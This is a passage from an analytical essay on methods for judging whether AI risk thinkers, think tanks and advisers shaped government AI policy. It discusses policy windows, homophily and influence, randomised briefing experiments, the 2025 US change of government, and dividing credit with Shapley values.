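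On 4 September, state lawmakers who had led work on AI safety laws called for initiatives to "pace the frontier", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The phrase is unusual enough that it probably came from the employees' letter. But the lawmakers had been regulating AI before July, and they asked the companies to act immediately, which the employees had not done. The employees probably gave them a useful phrase for a concern they already had.

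### Kingdon's policy windows

If a shock can explain so much, AI risk thinkers might seem to deserve little credit or blame. The main reply comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied federal health and transport policy in the 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes, or "streams", that run largely separately:

- problems: officials come to see some condition as needing action, often after a crisis;
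- policies: specialists develop and discuss proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested;
- politics: elections, public opinion and pressure from organised groups change what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a problem or a political change makes action possible. It usually closes soon, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, fail and give up, or turn to something else. That leaves little time to invent a solution, so proposals that specialists have already worked out have an advantage. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in a proposal, wait for a window and then present it as the answer to the new problem. In Kingdon's account, a proposal also has to look workable, fit specialists' values and seem likely to win political acceptance.

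On this view, a shock creates demand for action, and earlier work determines which proposals are ready to meet it. In their announcement, for example, Lieu and Moran linked a bill they had already drafted to a problem that had become public two days earlier. Shutdown powers were not a new idea. Bengio had proposed an off-switch to the Senate in December 2023, and California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

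The break-in strengthened the case for a government off-switch, but it also strengthened the case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which no government could easily switch off. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Its members were frustrated that Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models and had used Chinese ones instead. Willison also records a public letter defending open-weight models that same week.

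Kingdon's theory is less helpful to people who want credit for an idea. He thought that tracing an idea to its origin led to an infinite regress, since every proposal has predecessors, and found it more useful to ask why officials became receptive. An advocate who says "we had the proposal ready" still has to show that officials used that version and would not have found a similar one elsewhere.

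The theory is also easy to apply to almost any policy after the fact, because every policy follows some problem, some proposal and some political change. Evidence can therefore count against an explanation of this kind only if it gives the same details as any other claim of influence.

### Separating the shock from the prepared idea

Drafts written before the event are the most useful evidence. If a provision was already in one, the event did not create it, although it may have brought the vote or announcement forward. The investigator should then look for changes made after the event. The Kill Switch Act, as Politico described it on 23 July, had the same revenue threshold ($500 million), computing threshold ($100 million) and maximum daily fine ($20 million) as the draft of 13 July. The break-in apparently changed how the sponsors presented the bill more than what these clauses required.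 To show that it also changed the timing, an investigator would need evidence such as an office calendar showing that the introduction had been planned for a later date.

An old draft does not show who wrote it, and it may have been a response to an earlier shock. A version of the Kill Switch Act from before 12 June would be much more informative than the one from July. If the earlier version already contained the emergency power, neither the shutdown of Anthropic's models nor the break-in could be the original reason for that power.

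Details of a government's response that the event does not explain can also point to the influence of thinkers. ChatGPT's best-known faults in early 2023 were false answers, bias and help with cheating at school. Those faults would not lead a government to hold a summit on biological weapons and loss of control, so those subjects must have come from somewhere else. AI risk thinkers had worked on them for years, which makes the summit's choice of subjects the strongest evidence of their influence on Britain.

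Even so, the ideas may have reached London through companies. The report OpenAI published with GPT-4 described how Christiano's Alignment Research Center had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. An official who learned of such tests from OpenAI would have picked up the centre's idea without meeting its staff. Asking whether a decision followed contact with thinkers or with companies can therefore miss ideas that passed from thinkers to officials through companies.

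Finally, the investigator can look at governments that experienced the shock but had no contact with the thinkers. ChatGPT alarmed officials in many countries in the spring of 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March over privacy, and in April China's internet regulator proposed rules requiring chatbots' output to conform to "core socialist values". Both acted quickly, and neither focused on human extinction. This fits the view that the shock explains why governments acted urgently, while local ideas explain what they did. The Italian case is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a privacy regulator could act only on privacy, whatever its staff feared.

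## Officials who choose their advisers, and advisers who follow officials

Selective recruitment, in which officials hire or consult people who already agree with them, can also produce agreement without a shock or any persuasion. The British government may have recruited this way when it appointed Ian Hogarth. On an influence map, selective recruitment looks just like successful advice, because in both cases an adviser with known views arrives and a policy that fits those views follows.

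### Fellows who change nothing

In a hypothetical legislature of 1,000 offices, 300 already care about AI risk. Of these, 60% take a fellow who specialises in the subject, compared with 20% of the other 700. Over the next year, 50% of the offices that already cared and 10% of the others introduce a bill on AI risk. The fellows have no effect on either rate.

| | Offices with a fellow | Introduced a bill | Offices without a fellow | Introduced a bill |
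|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already cared | 180 | 90 (50%) | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Did not care | 140 | 14 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| All offices | 320 | 104 (32.5%) | 680 | 116 (17.1%) |

Offices with a fellow are nearly twice as likely to introduce a bill, but only because more than half of those offices cared about the subject before they had one. It would be wrong for a funder to report the difference as a success or for an opponent to report it as capture.

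The arithmetic is the same as for a common shock, but this problem is harder to correct because chatbot release dates are public, while nobody publishes how much each senator worried about AI before asking for a fellow. Suppose the investigator uses earlier speeches on AI risk as a substitute, and that 80% of the offices that care about the issue have given such a speech, compared with 10% of the others. Among offices that gave a speech, 46% of those with a fellow introduce a bill, compared with 35% of those without one. Among offices that gave no speech, the rates are 19% and 12%. The correction makes the false effect smaller but doesn't remove it, because a speech is an imperfect sign of what an office cares about.

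### Why similarity and influence look alike

Statisticians call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily, and the spread of a behaviour along ties contagion. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data on a network generally cannot separate the two. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges or share a taste for danger that nobody recorded. The bridge may also be collapsing, a common shock that would lead both to jump.

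The unrecorded taste for danger causes the most trouble. In an AI case, let *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ be the lasting beliefs of an official *i* and an adviser *j*, such as how much each fears China's military. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the official hires the adviser. *Y*ⱼ(*t* − 1) is what the adviser recommended last year, and *Y*ᵢ(*t*) is what the official decides this year. With arrows that mean "causes", the problem looks like this:

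*Y*ⱼ(*t* − 1) ← *X*ⱼ → *A*ᵢⱼ ← *X*ᵢ → *Y*ᵢ(*t*)

An adviser's recommendation predicts an official's decision even if the official never read it. The recommendation reflects the adviser's beliefs, which are likely to resemble those of the official who hired the adviser, and the official's beliefs help determine the decision. Controlling for the official's earlier decisions does not eliminate this correlation, because those decisions only partly reveal the official's beliefs.

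The direction of ties can suggest influence where there is none. Some researchers had hoped to use it to detect influence. For example, if officials cite a think tank that never cites them, and their positions follow the think tank's more closely than its positions follow theirs, the think tank seems to be influencing the officials. Shalizi and Thomas tested this idea on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person named one friend, favoring people near the middle of the range on a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the analysis still found the lopsided pattern that real influence would produce.

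An investigator can separate similarity from influence by observing either all the traits that affect officials' decisions or all the traits that affect whom they hire. In government, the traits that affect hiring may be easier to observe, because hiring produces applications, shortlists and interview notes. Strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships might also help, but Shalizi and Thomas could not find any that would be enough alone.

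Later methods still depend on similar assumptions. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, studied whether a text-message service for contacting local officials increased political participation in 16 Ugandan villages. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, much as a committee chair attracts more advisers than a new member. Liu's method requires data on the traits that affect whom people have ties with, whether they use the service and whether they participate. When data on some traits are missing, Liu estimates them from the pattern of ties, but doesn't prove that this works. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) reports that adjusting for hidden similarity in a network of 153 nodes changed the results, and that influence remained hard to distinguish from similarity.

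Shalizi and Thomas also proposed a test that doesn't use data on the ties. The researcher splits everyone at random into two halves, checks whether one half's past behaviour helps to predict the other half's present behaviour, and repeats this with many different splits. In *Contagion, Confounding, and Causality* (2023), Uppala and Desmarais applied the test to 50 years of democracy scores for 118 countries and found evidence that democracy spreads between them. But in their simulations the test was unreliable with fewer than ten time periods, and yearly data on AI policy since ChatGPT would supply about four. A positive result also wouldn't show how strong the influence was or which ties carried it.

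In his notes on *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, Shalizi writes that he is convinced social influence happens, but that most studies of it "provide us with no information whatsoever". His result with Thomas concerns what researchers can establish from social ties and behaviour alone. A memo in which an official explains a change of mind is a different kind of evidence, so an investigator with access to an office's files may learn more than one with data on a much larger network.

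### Nevo's reply

A VentureBeat reporter wrote about a RAND paper on protecting model weights, then discovered that all five of its authors, including Sella Nevo, Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott, had strong connections to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund both the paper and Nevo's centre at RAND. In December 2023, Nevo told the reporter that anyone with a long career in AI security had probably dealt with effective altruists.

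The strength of Nevo's answer depends on how common such connections were. If 80% of qualified researchers had them, five authors chosen without regard to the movement would all have them about 33% of the time. If only 20% did, the figure would be about 0.03%. Nobody has published the actual share, and researchers tend to choose co-authors they know, so the true chance is higher than calculated here. The answer also explains knowing people in the movement better than it explains commitment to it. In a profile on an effective altruism site, Nevo expressed excitement about "almost anything EA-related" and offered to help with other people's plans.

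Effective altruists had also worked to enlarge the pool of candidates. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, recommended securing advanced AI systems as a potentially high-impact job, and Anthropic's security chief ran a book club for sympathisers because the movement needed more people with security skills. An official who simply hired the best candidate might therefore end up with an effective altruist. The movement would then have influenced who was available without changing the official's preferences.

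Donors also select people, and the Washington Examiner notes that they often support those who already agree with them. What recipients wrote before the grant is the best evidence of whether a donor chose them for their views or bought their agreement.

Nevo also said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the 2023 executive order. That may well be true, but RAND colleagues of his had helped draft the order.

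Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, made a stronger claim to VentureBeat a month later. He said officials had been working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre and by then ran Gladstone AI, which sold its services to the government, so he had reasons to credit officials. Pentagon papers from before the think tanks arrived could show whether officials were already worried about the same dangers.

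### Experts who adapt to the government

Governments can also influence what thinkers and think tanks say, for example by funding their research. A department that pays for research usually chooses the question, and a researcher who wants the next contract has a reason to care about the department's priorities.

Officials invite back the experts they find useful and stop calling the others. After a few years, the experts with access may all sound like officials, even if none of them has changed their mind.

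Experts also recast their arguments to suit their readers. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Anthropic and Google framed their submissions in similar terms. Transformer reports that Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this had been a sales pitch.

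A group can recast its argument for a new audience without changing what it asks for. A think tank might request the same safety tests in a paper for AI researchers and a memo to the Pentagon, changing only the reasons it gives. But if the memo leaves out the paper's call for talks with China, the expected reader has affected the recommendations too. AI risk groups had some incentive to make such cuts after the NSCAI disregarded their request not to focus only on great-power competition.

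### Four checks

The table shows what an investigator would expect to find under each explanation.

| Check | The adviser persuaded the officials | The officials chose a like-minded adviser | The adviser followed the officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views recorded before hiring | They differed, and the officials moved | They already matched | They differed, and the adviser moved |
| A think tank's output after new government money | Its position stays the same | Its position stays the same | Its position moves towards the government's |
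| Failed applicants | Offices that got an adviser act differently from those that missed out | Both act alike | Both act alike |
| Unwelcome advice | Officials sometimes accept it | Officials usually refuse it | The adviser rarely offers it |

**Views before hiring.** *Spatiotemporal network structure among “friends of friends” reveals contagious disease process* applies a version of this check to infections in birds. The researchers asked whether one bird's infection was associated with infection in another that it could not have infected, because the contacts had happened in the wrong order. Such a link would suggest that the birds were alike in some other way. If the invented offices had behaved the same way a year earlier, their figures would already have been 32.5% and 17.1% before any fellow arrived.

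A grant can change what a think tank publishes without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a think tank publishes ten papers a year, two of which favour tighter export controls. It then receives a defence grant, hires more staff and publishes 20 papers a year, eight of which favour tighter controls. The share in favour has doubled from 20% to 40%, even if the original staff still write ten papers with two in favour and the recruits write the other ten with six in favour. The recruits' earlier writings would show whether they adapted to the funder or already held that view.

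**Failed applicants.** Shalizi and Thomas describe a way to separate the effect of similarity from that of influence, by finding a third person who resembles the first just as much but can't influence them. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used it to study how a wife's death affects her husband, with ex-wives as the comparison. Offices that asked for a fellow but didn't get one could serve as a similar comparison. If fellows were assigned by luck in the invented legislature, the offices without one would also introduce bills 32.5% of the time, and the fellows' apparent effect would vanish. The check fails if the programme gave its fellows to the keenest offices. If officials repeatedly rejected equally qualified candidates for a government job who held other views, they were probably selecting for agreement.

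If officials accept every proposal an adviser makes, the adviser may be very persuasive, or may propose only what officials already want. Records of rejected proposals help investigators tell which, but think tanks seldom publicize them, so investigators usually have to request the memos.

### Did think tanks make Washington more hawkish on China?

The best-known charge of this kind comes from Jacob Davis, who writes for the socialist magazine Jacobin. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), he called longtermists "key players" in the chip controls of October 2022, while noting that many commentators credited more conventional protectionist and anti-China forces. His 2024 article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, went further and argued that think tanks with access to the Biden White House had used that access to push for a hard line against China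 by presenting AI as a new arms race.

The think tanks seem more likely to have directed Washington's existing hostility to China towards AI chips than to have increased it, because the hostility came earlier. In August 2018, months before CSET existed, Congress gave the Commerce Department what War on the Rocks calls unprecedented powers over exports of emerging technologies. Sullivan and Campbell (2019), in *Competition Without Catastrophe*, wrote of a "growing consensus" that the era of engagement with China was over. Their views on China were on record well before they took senior White House posts under Biden and worked with CSET's former staff there.

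Others had also promoted the idea of a race. Transformer says Americans began to fear losing one in 2017, when China published a national AI plan, and that companies soon used the fear against regulation. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, might prefer to see industry blamed. But the article also names two of that funder's grantees, CSET and RAND, among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, which is more credible because it goes against the funder's interest. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a key to national security.

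*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That phrase covers officials, companies and think tanks, so it doesn't show who influenced whom. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so his conclusion and the article should not count as independent evidence.

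The narrower claim has better support. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls and that he had approved them by early 2022, when several people from CSET held White House posts. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, discussed its influence on the analysis behind the controls in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. CSET's leaders have an obvious interest in taking such credit, although Toner also thought the strategy had since become muddled. A commenter with less to gain disputed much of Davis's first article but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor, in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

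But hawkish officials may have hired these people for the chip plan they already had. CSET offered more than one view. Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, acknowledges that CSET analyst Jack Corrigan had advocated a talent-based strategy since 2021 and warned in December 2024 against relying on computing power alone. Davis dismisses this as the think tank hedging its bets. It could equally mean that officials listened to the CSET researchers whose proposals suited them. However, the people with the chip plan were inside the government, so they had far more opportunity to persuade doubters.

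The change of government in 2025 is a partial test of advisers' influence, because much of the advice stayed the same while the officials changed. Davis observed in February that Saif Khan and other CSET alumni still held posts at Commerce. Anthropic urged the new administration to keep the controls on chip exports, but the administration rescinded a Biden-era rule on them. It then blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China until the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow them, according to Phenomenal World (2025). If advisers could make any government favor strict chip controls, the policy should have survived better.

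The test is imperfect because Trump also brought in new advisers, several with ties to the investors and companies that wanted looser rules. Washington also had not given up on export controls, since Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) were still arguing against relying on them in July 2026 in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. The H20 decision also counts against the idea that officials listen only to people who agree with them. Trump's administration had a recorded position, Huang argued against it, and the position changed. This is much better evidence of persuasion than the presence of like-minded staff.

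Critics on the right make the opposite charge. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation claims that effective altruists "think we should let China win the AI race". Both sides can find examples because effective altruists are divided. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, another forum thread, one participant argues that export controls are enough to start an arms race, while another notes that the controls are popular among people who work on AI policy.

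A second simulation by Shalizi and Thomas suggests how a group can acquire a position that its philosophy doesn't require. They gave people one of two fixed traits, made those with the same trait more likely to be friends, and assigned everyone a choice by coin toss. People then copied their friends' choices. One choice became common among people with one trait, although the trait had no effect on anyone's choice. The association could reverse within a single run. Effective altruists in Washington might favour chip controls because their colleagues do, and a different circle might have settled on talks with China.

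Longtermists will also look hawkish by definition if critics count everyone who fears both AI and China as a longtermist. Davis counted Eric Schmidt among the longtermists who advanced the controls. Several forum commenters objected that Schmidt worried about AI without holding longtermist views and seemed to want America to develop the technology before its rivals.

Ideas more specific than hawkishness would be easier to trace. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, policymakers took up the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. If a White House memo written before Biden approved the chip controls in early 2022 justified them in those terms, that would suggest that AI risk thinkers had supplied the reasoning. If the memos mention only missiles, supercomputers and Huawei, the officials probably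 had their own reasons.

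## Comparing offices and governments with and without the contact

White House memos may stay closed for decades. Without them, an investigator can still compare officials who had some contact with officials who had none, as long as the officials' own views didn't determine who had contact. Random selection is the best way to ensure this. If a group draws lots to decide which half of the offices to brief, offices already concerned about AI risk should split about evenly between the halves, so selective recruitment can't explain a large difference between them later. Researchers have run experiments like this in other areas of policy.

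### Research for mayors

The experiment most like a policy briefing took place in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for incoming mayors in late 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session and left 937 others uninvited. A presenter described reminder letters, a cheap way to get more taxpayers to pay on time, and gave the results of experiments testing them. About 15 to 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned town officials and asked whether their town sent such letters.

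Attending the session raised the probability of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% among the uninvited. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and the keenest ones were probably more likely to come. The researchers therefore used everyone's invitation status to estimate the effect:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not) / (attendance if invited − attendance if not)

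An invitation must have raised adoption by only about 4 points, since 10.3 × 0.379 ≈ 3.9. This calculation assumes that invitations affected adoption only through attendance. The researchers later e-mailed a summary to invited mayors who had not attended, which could violate that assumption, but few of them opened the link.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% range runs from about zero to 21 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two other findings make it more believable. Tax officials in the towns whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, and the session had no effect on electronic purchasing, which it did not cover.

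ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers use much the same channel, but a briefing on a contested AI law would probably change less. A mayor can start sending letters without asking anyone, and few people lobby against the letters, whereas a lawmaker who wants to license AI models needs a majority and will face opposition from companies. There are also no experiments showing that a licence prevents catastrophe. Hjort and colleagues add that mayors may respond differently to sources they trust less than their own association.

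### Lobbyists who lose or gain a connection

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so the loss reflects whom they knew. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior politicians. *The Power of K Street*, by the same researchers, used an earlier version of the study and put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist.

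The lobbyist's revenue did not slip before the senator's departure, as it would have if the senator's declining fortunes had hurt them both. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes the earlier version of the paper as finding the same drop after a small set of unexpected departures.

Former officials who now advocate on AI policy from outside government, such as Mark Beall, are in a similar position. But the study measured what clients pay for access, and that access may not get them results. Draca (2012) acknowledges in *The revolving door* that the researchers had no direct evidence of a payback for clients, though he thinks the clients must expect one.

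The Horizon fellows and CSET's staff moved in the opposite direction, into government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 lobbyists who took jobs in Congress or federal agencies. When a lobbyist took such a job, their old firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year. The increase was about 40% for jobs in Congress and 20% for jobs in the executive branch. It came mainly from existing clients, who seem to have paid extra for the connection. More than 35% of these lobbyists later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those returned to their old firm.

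Because these jobs were not assigned at random, Egerod and McCrain compared each firm with similar firms that had the same history of connections. A think tank has no lobbying clients, so the nearest equivalent to the lobbying firms' revenue would be the grants it receives after an employee enters government. Like that revenue, the grants would show how much the connection was worth to those providing the money, but not whether the employee changed a policy.

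### Donors who ask for a meeting

In summer 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that the group described the members as donors in its e-mails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in its e-mails to the other 127. The table adds the number of offices that each percentage represents.

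| Most senior person offered | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% (8 offices) | 2.4% (3 offices) |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 18.8% (12) | 5.5% (7) |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% (33) | 56.7% (72) |

The word "donors" made a meeting with someone powerful much more likely, though it did not raise the chance of getting a meeting at all. The first row is based on only 11 offices, so the true ratio could be well above or below five to one, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The bill gained nine cosponsors during the study, the same share of each group, which is too few to show whether better access changed anyone's position.

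In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better access. The two results can both be right, because the law requires offices to answer records requests but lets members of Congress choose whom to meet.

The closest AI parallels to the experiment are donors to Leading the Future and to Public First Action's super PACs. They give far more than most of CREDO's members could, and lawmakers can look up many of their names, so their donations may have a larger effect on access. The experiment is a poor guide to the effect of Coefficient Giving's grants to think tanks, because the grants do not fund election campaigns.

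### Designs for AI policy

An advocacy group that can't brief every lawmaker at once could choose the order at random. It might invite half of them this spring and the rest a year later, using the second half as a comparison group until then. The investigator could first pair offices with similar ideologies, committee seats and records on AI, then toss a coin to decide which office in each pair is invited first. Before sending any invitations, the investigator should publish the outcomes to be counted, such as questions, amendments and cosponsorships. The main comparison should include everyone invited, whether or not they came. As a check, the investigator can count the same outcomes on an unrelated subject, such as fisheries, which a briefing on AI should not affect. An industry group could run the same experiment with its own briefings.

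Lawmakers talk to one another, and if a briefed senator persuades one still waiting for a briefing, the two groups become more alike and the experiment understates the briefing's effect. Drawing lots among whole committees or state delegations instead of individual offices would reduce this problem, but there are far fewer of them.

Fellowships are harder to randomise because fellows and offices need to suit each other, but a programme could still draw lots among borderline offices. Suppose 40 offices apply for 20 fellows. Ten are clearly good hosts and each get a fellow, ten are clearly unsuitable and get none, and the programme draws lots among the other 20 for the remaining ten fellows. Researchers can then fairly compare the ten winners with the ten losers, but the result applies only to borderline offices.

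Without a lottery, an investigator can compare how offices changed over time. Suppose the share of offices introducing a bill on AI risk rises from 10% to 30% among those that get a fellow, and from 5% to 15% among those that do not. The estimated effect is

(30 − 10) − (15 − 5) = 10 percentage points

Comparing the two groups only after the fellows arrived would have given 15 points, and comparing the first group before and after would have given 20. The estimate of 10 is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the fellows. That is doubtful for 2023, when ChatGPT may have affected offices interested in technology more than others. Data from several earlier years would show whether the two groups had been changing by similar amounts. Egerod and McCrain warn that common versions of this method can give biased results, or even the wrong sign, when people arrive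 and leave at different times.

A fellow's departure may be better evidence of their influence than their arrival, because offices probably ask for a fellow when their interest in AI is already growing, while a fellowship usually ends on a date fixed in advance. If the office's work on AI risk drops sharply when the fellow leaves, as the lobbyists' revenue did, the fellow was probably producing it. If the work continues, the fellow may have persuaded the office, or the office may have been convinced already.

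### The sample-size problem

Suppose 15 offices have a fellow, 85 do not, and 20% of offices without one introduce a bill on AI risk. Even if chance had decided which offices got a fellow, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time is approximately

2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

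where *p* is the base rate and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For these offices the result is

2.8 × √[0.20 × 0.80 × (1/15 + 1/85)] ≈ 0.31

So the rate among offices with a fellow would have to be about 51%, or eight offices out of 15 instead of the expected three. A more exact formula gives a detectable difference of about 35 points, because rates near 50% vary more by chance. The table uses the simpler formula.

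| Offices with a fellow | Offices without | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 31 points |
| 15 | 520 | 29 points |
| 50 | 50 | 22 points |
| 267 | 268 | 10 points |

Adding hundreds of offices without fellows barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only 15 offices with fellows. A researcher would have to place fellows with half of the 535 voting members of Congress to detect an effect of 10 points, about the size of the one in Brazil.

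If the true effect of fellows were 10 points, a study comparing 15 offices with 85 would detect it only about 15% of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 22 points to be significant, so any significant positive result would be more than double the true effect. A funder might wrongly publish that result as proof of success, and an opponent of the programme could wrongly cite a null result as proof that the fellows did nothing.

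Studies of briefings need even larger samples, because many lawmakers will decline the invitation. If an invitation has an effect of 4 points, as in Brazil, detecting it would take more than 3,000 offices. The American states have more than 7,000 legislators, so they suit such an experiment better than Congress does. Studies of fellows could pool several years of placements, or count something more common than bills, such as questions at hearings.

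### January 2025 as a rough test

A change of government removes many officials at once. Bruce Reed, Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan left the White House with Biden in January 2025. If federal policy on AI risk depended on people like them, it should have weakened when they left.

The safety institute continued, but it changed considerably. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described it as having $10 million, about a dozen staff and no regulatory powers. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired them within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the departure of the next director, Chris Fall, in July.

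By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress asked why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' article adds that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politics would affect the centre's findings, while others hoped the centre would get more money and attention.

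| Policy or body | After January 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large models and clusters | Trump revoked the order, and Commerce later withdrew the permanent rule | Ended |
| Safety institute | Two new names and several changes of director | Survived, with the same budget |
| The institute's public test reports | Stopped by August 2026 | Ended, at least for the time being |
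| Voluntary government tests before release | Order 14409 asked companies for access in June 2026 | Back in White House policy, with a role for CAISSI |
| Chip controls | Trump rescinded one Biden-era rule, and blocked and then allowed sales of the H20 | Partly survived |
| White House concern about catastrophic risk | Many officials thought the fears exaggerated | Partly returned, with the Super Intelligence Force |

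The end of compulsory reports fits the view that policy depended on Biden's officials. The rest of the table fits it less well, since the government resumed testing and studying AI risk without those officials. Vice President JD Vance, who warned against excessive regulation in early 2025, belongs to the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance held the same office throughout, so new personnel can't fully explain the administration's change. Events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face more likely led to the Force, but they can't explain the June order on testing, which came first.

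Biden's officials may still have made a difference in 2023, since they left behind an institute that could run tests when a later government wanted them. Some people with ties to AI safety groups, including Paul Christiano and several CSET alumni, stayed on for a time. The comparison is therefore between a government with many officials who had such ties and one with fewer.

This test is only a rough one because so much else changed at the same time. The president changed, Republicans took control of the Senate, and investors and technology executives gained much better access to the White House. On inauguration day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made many Americans worry about losing the AI race. Trump's party had also promised to repeal the 2023 order, so he would probably have repealed it even if all of Biden's advisers had stayed.

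How long a policy lasts also depends on its legal form. A president can revoke an order with a signature, while closing an office or rewriting export rules usually takes longer, so comparing parts of the same order is fairer. RAND probably shaped the compulsory reports, while the tests came mainly from the companies' own commitments. Trump revoked both, but only the tests had returned to White House policy by late 2026. The reports may have needed allies in the White House, but an administration that dislikes regulation would also prefer voluntary tests to compulsory reports, whoever first proposed them.

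Britain's governing party changed in July 2024, but its institute kept a much larger budget than the American one, so a change of party is not enough to weaken such an institute. The comparison is limited because the incoming Labour Party had campaigned for more regulation of powerful AI models. Its victory was therefore a much smaller threat to the British institute than Trump's was to the American one.

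The mid-term departure of one official is a cleaner test, because the president and the governing party stay the same. Fall's resignation is one example, and the move of the three CAISSI officials could be another. An investigator could compare what the centre tested, and what the White House asked of companies, before and after each date. This would be difficult because the centre's test plans are unpublished, and the investigator would have to obtain them. Fall may also have left because of a dispute that was already changing the centre's work, in which case the resignation would be a result of the change and not its cause.

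## Dividing credit and reporting the finding

Even when an investigator can show that outside advice changed a policy, several groups may have given that advice. Suppose a think tank and a consumer group both ask a senator for a rule, and the senator adopts it. One test is to ask, for each group, whether the senator would have adopted the rule without it. This works when there is a single cause, but when there are two, the credit adds up to strange totals.

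If either group's request would have been enough, removing one group changes nothing, so the test gives neither any credit. Yet the senator acted only because somebody asked. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If one of them had not invented it, the world would still have had the other's version, so each man's contribution under this test is zero.

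If the senator needed to hear from both groups, removing either one removes the rule. Each group then gets full credit, so the shares add up to 200%. Each could truthfully tell donors that the rule would not exist without it, and a donor who added up the two reports would count two rules instead of one.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to 100%. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, a paper written at RAND, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, imagine the parties arriving one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order:

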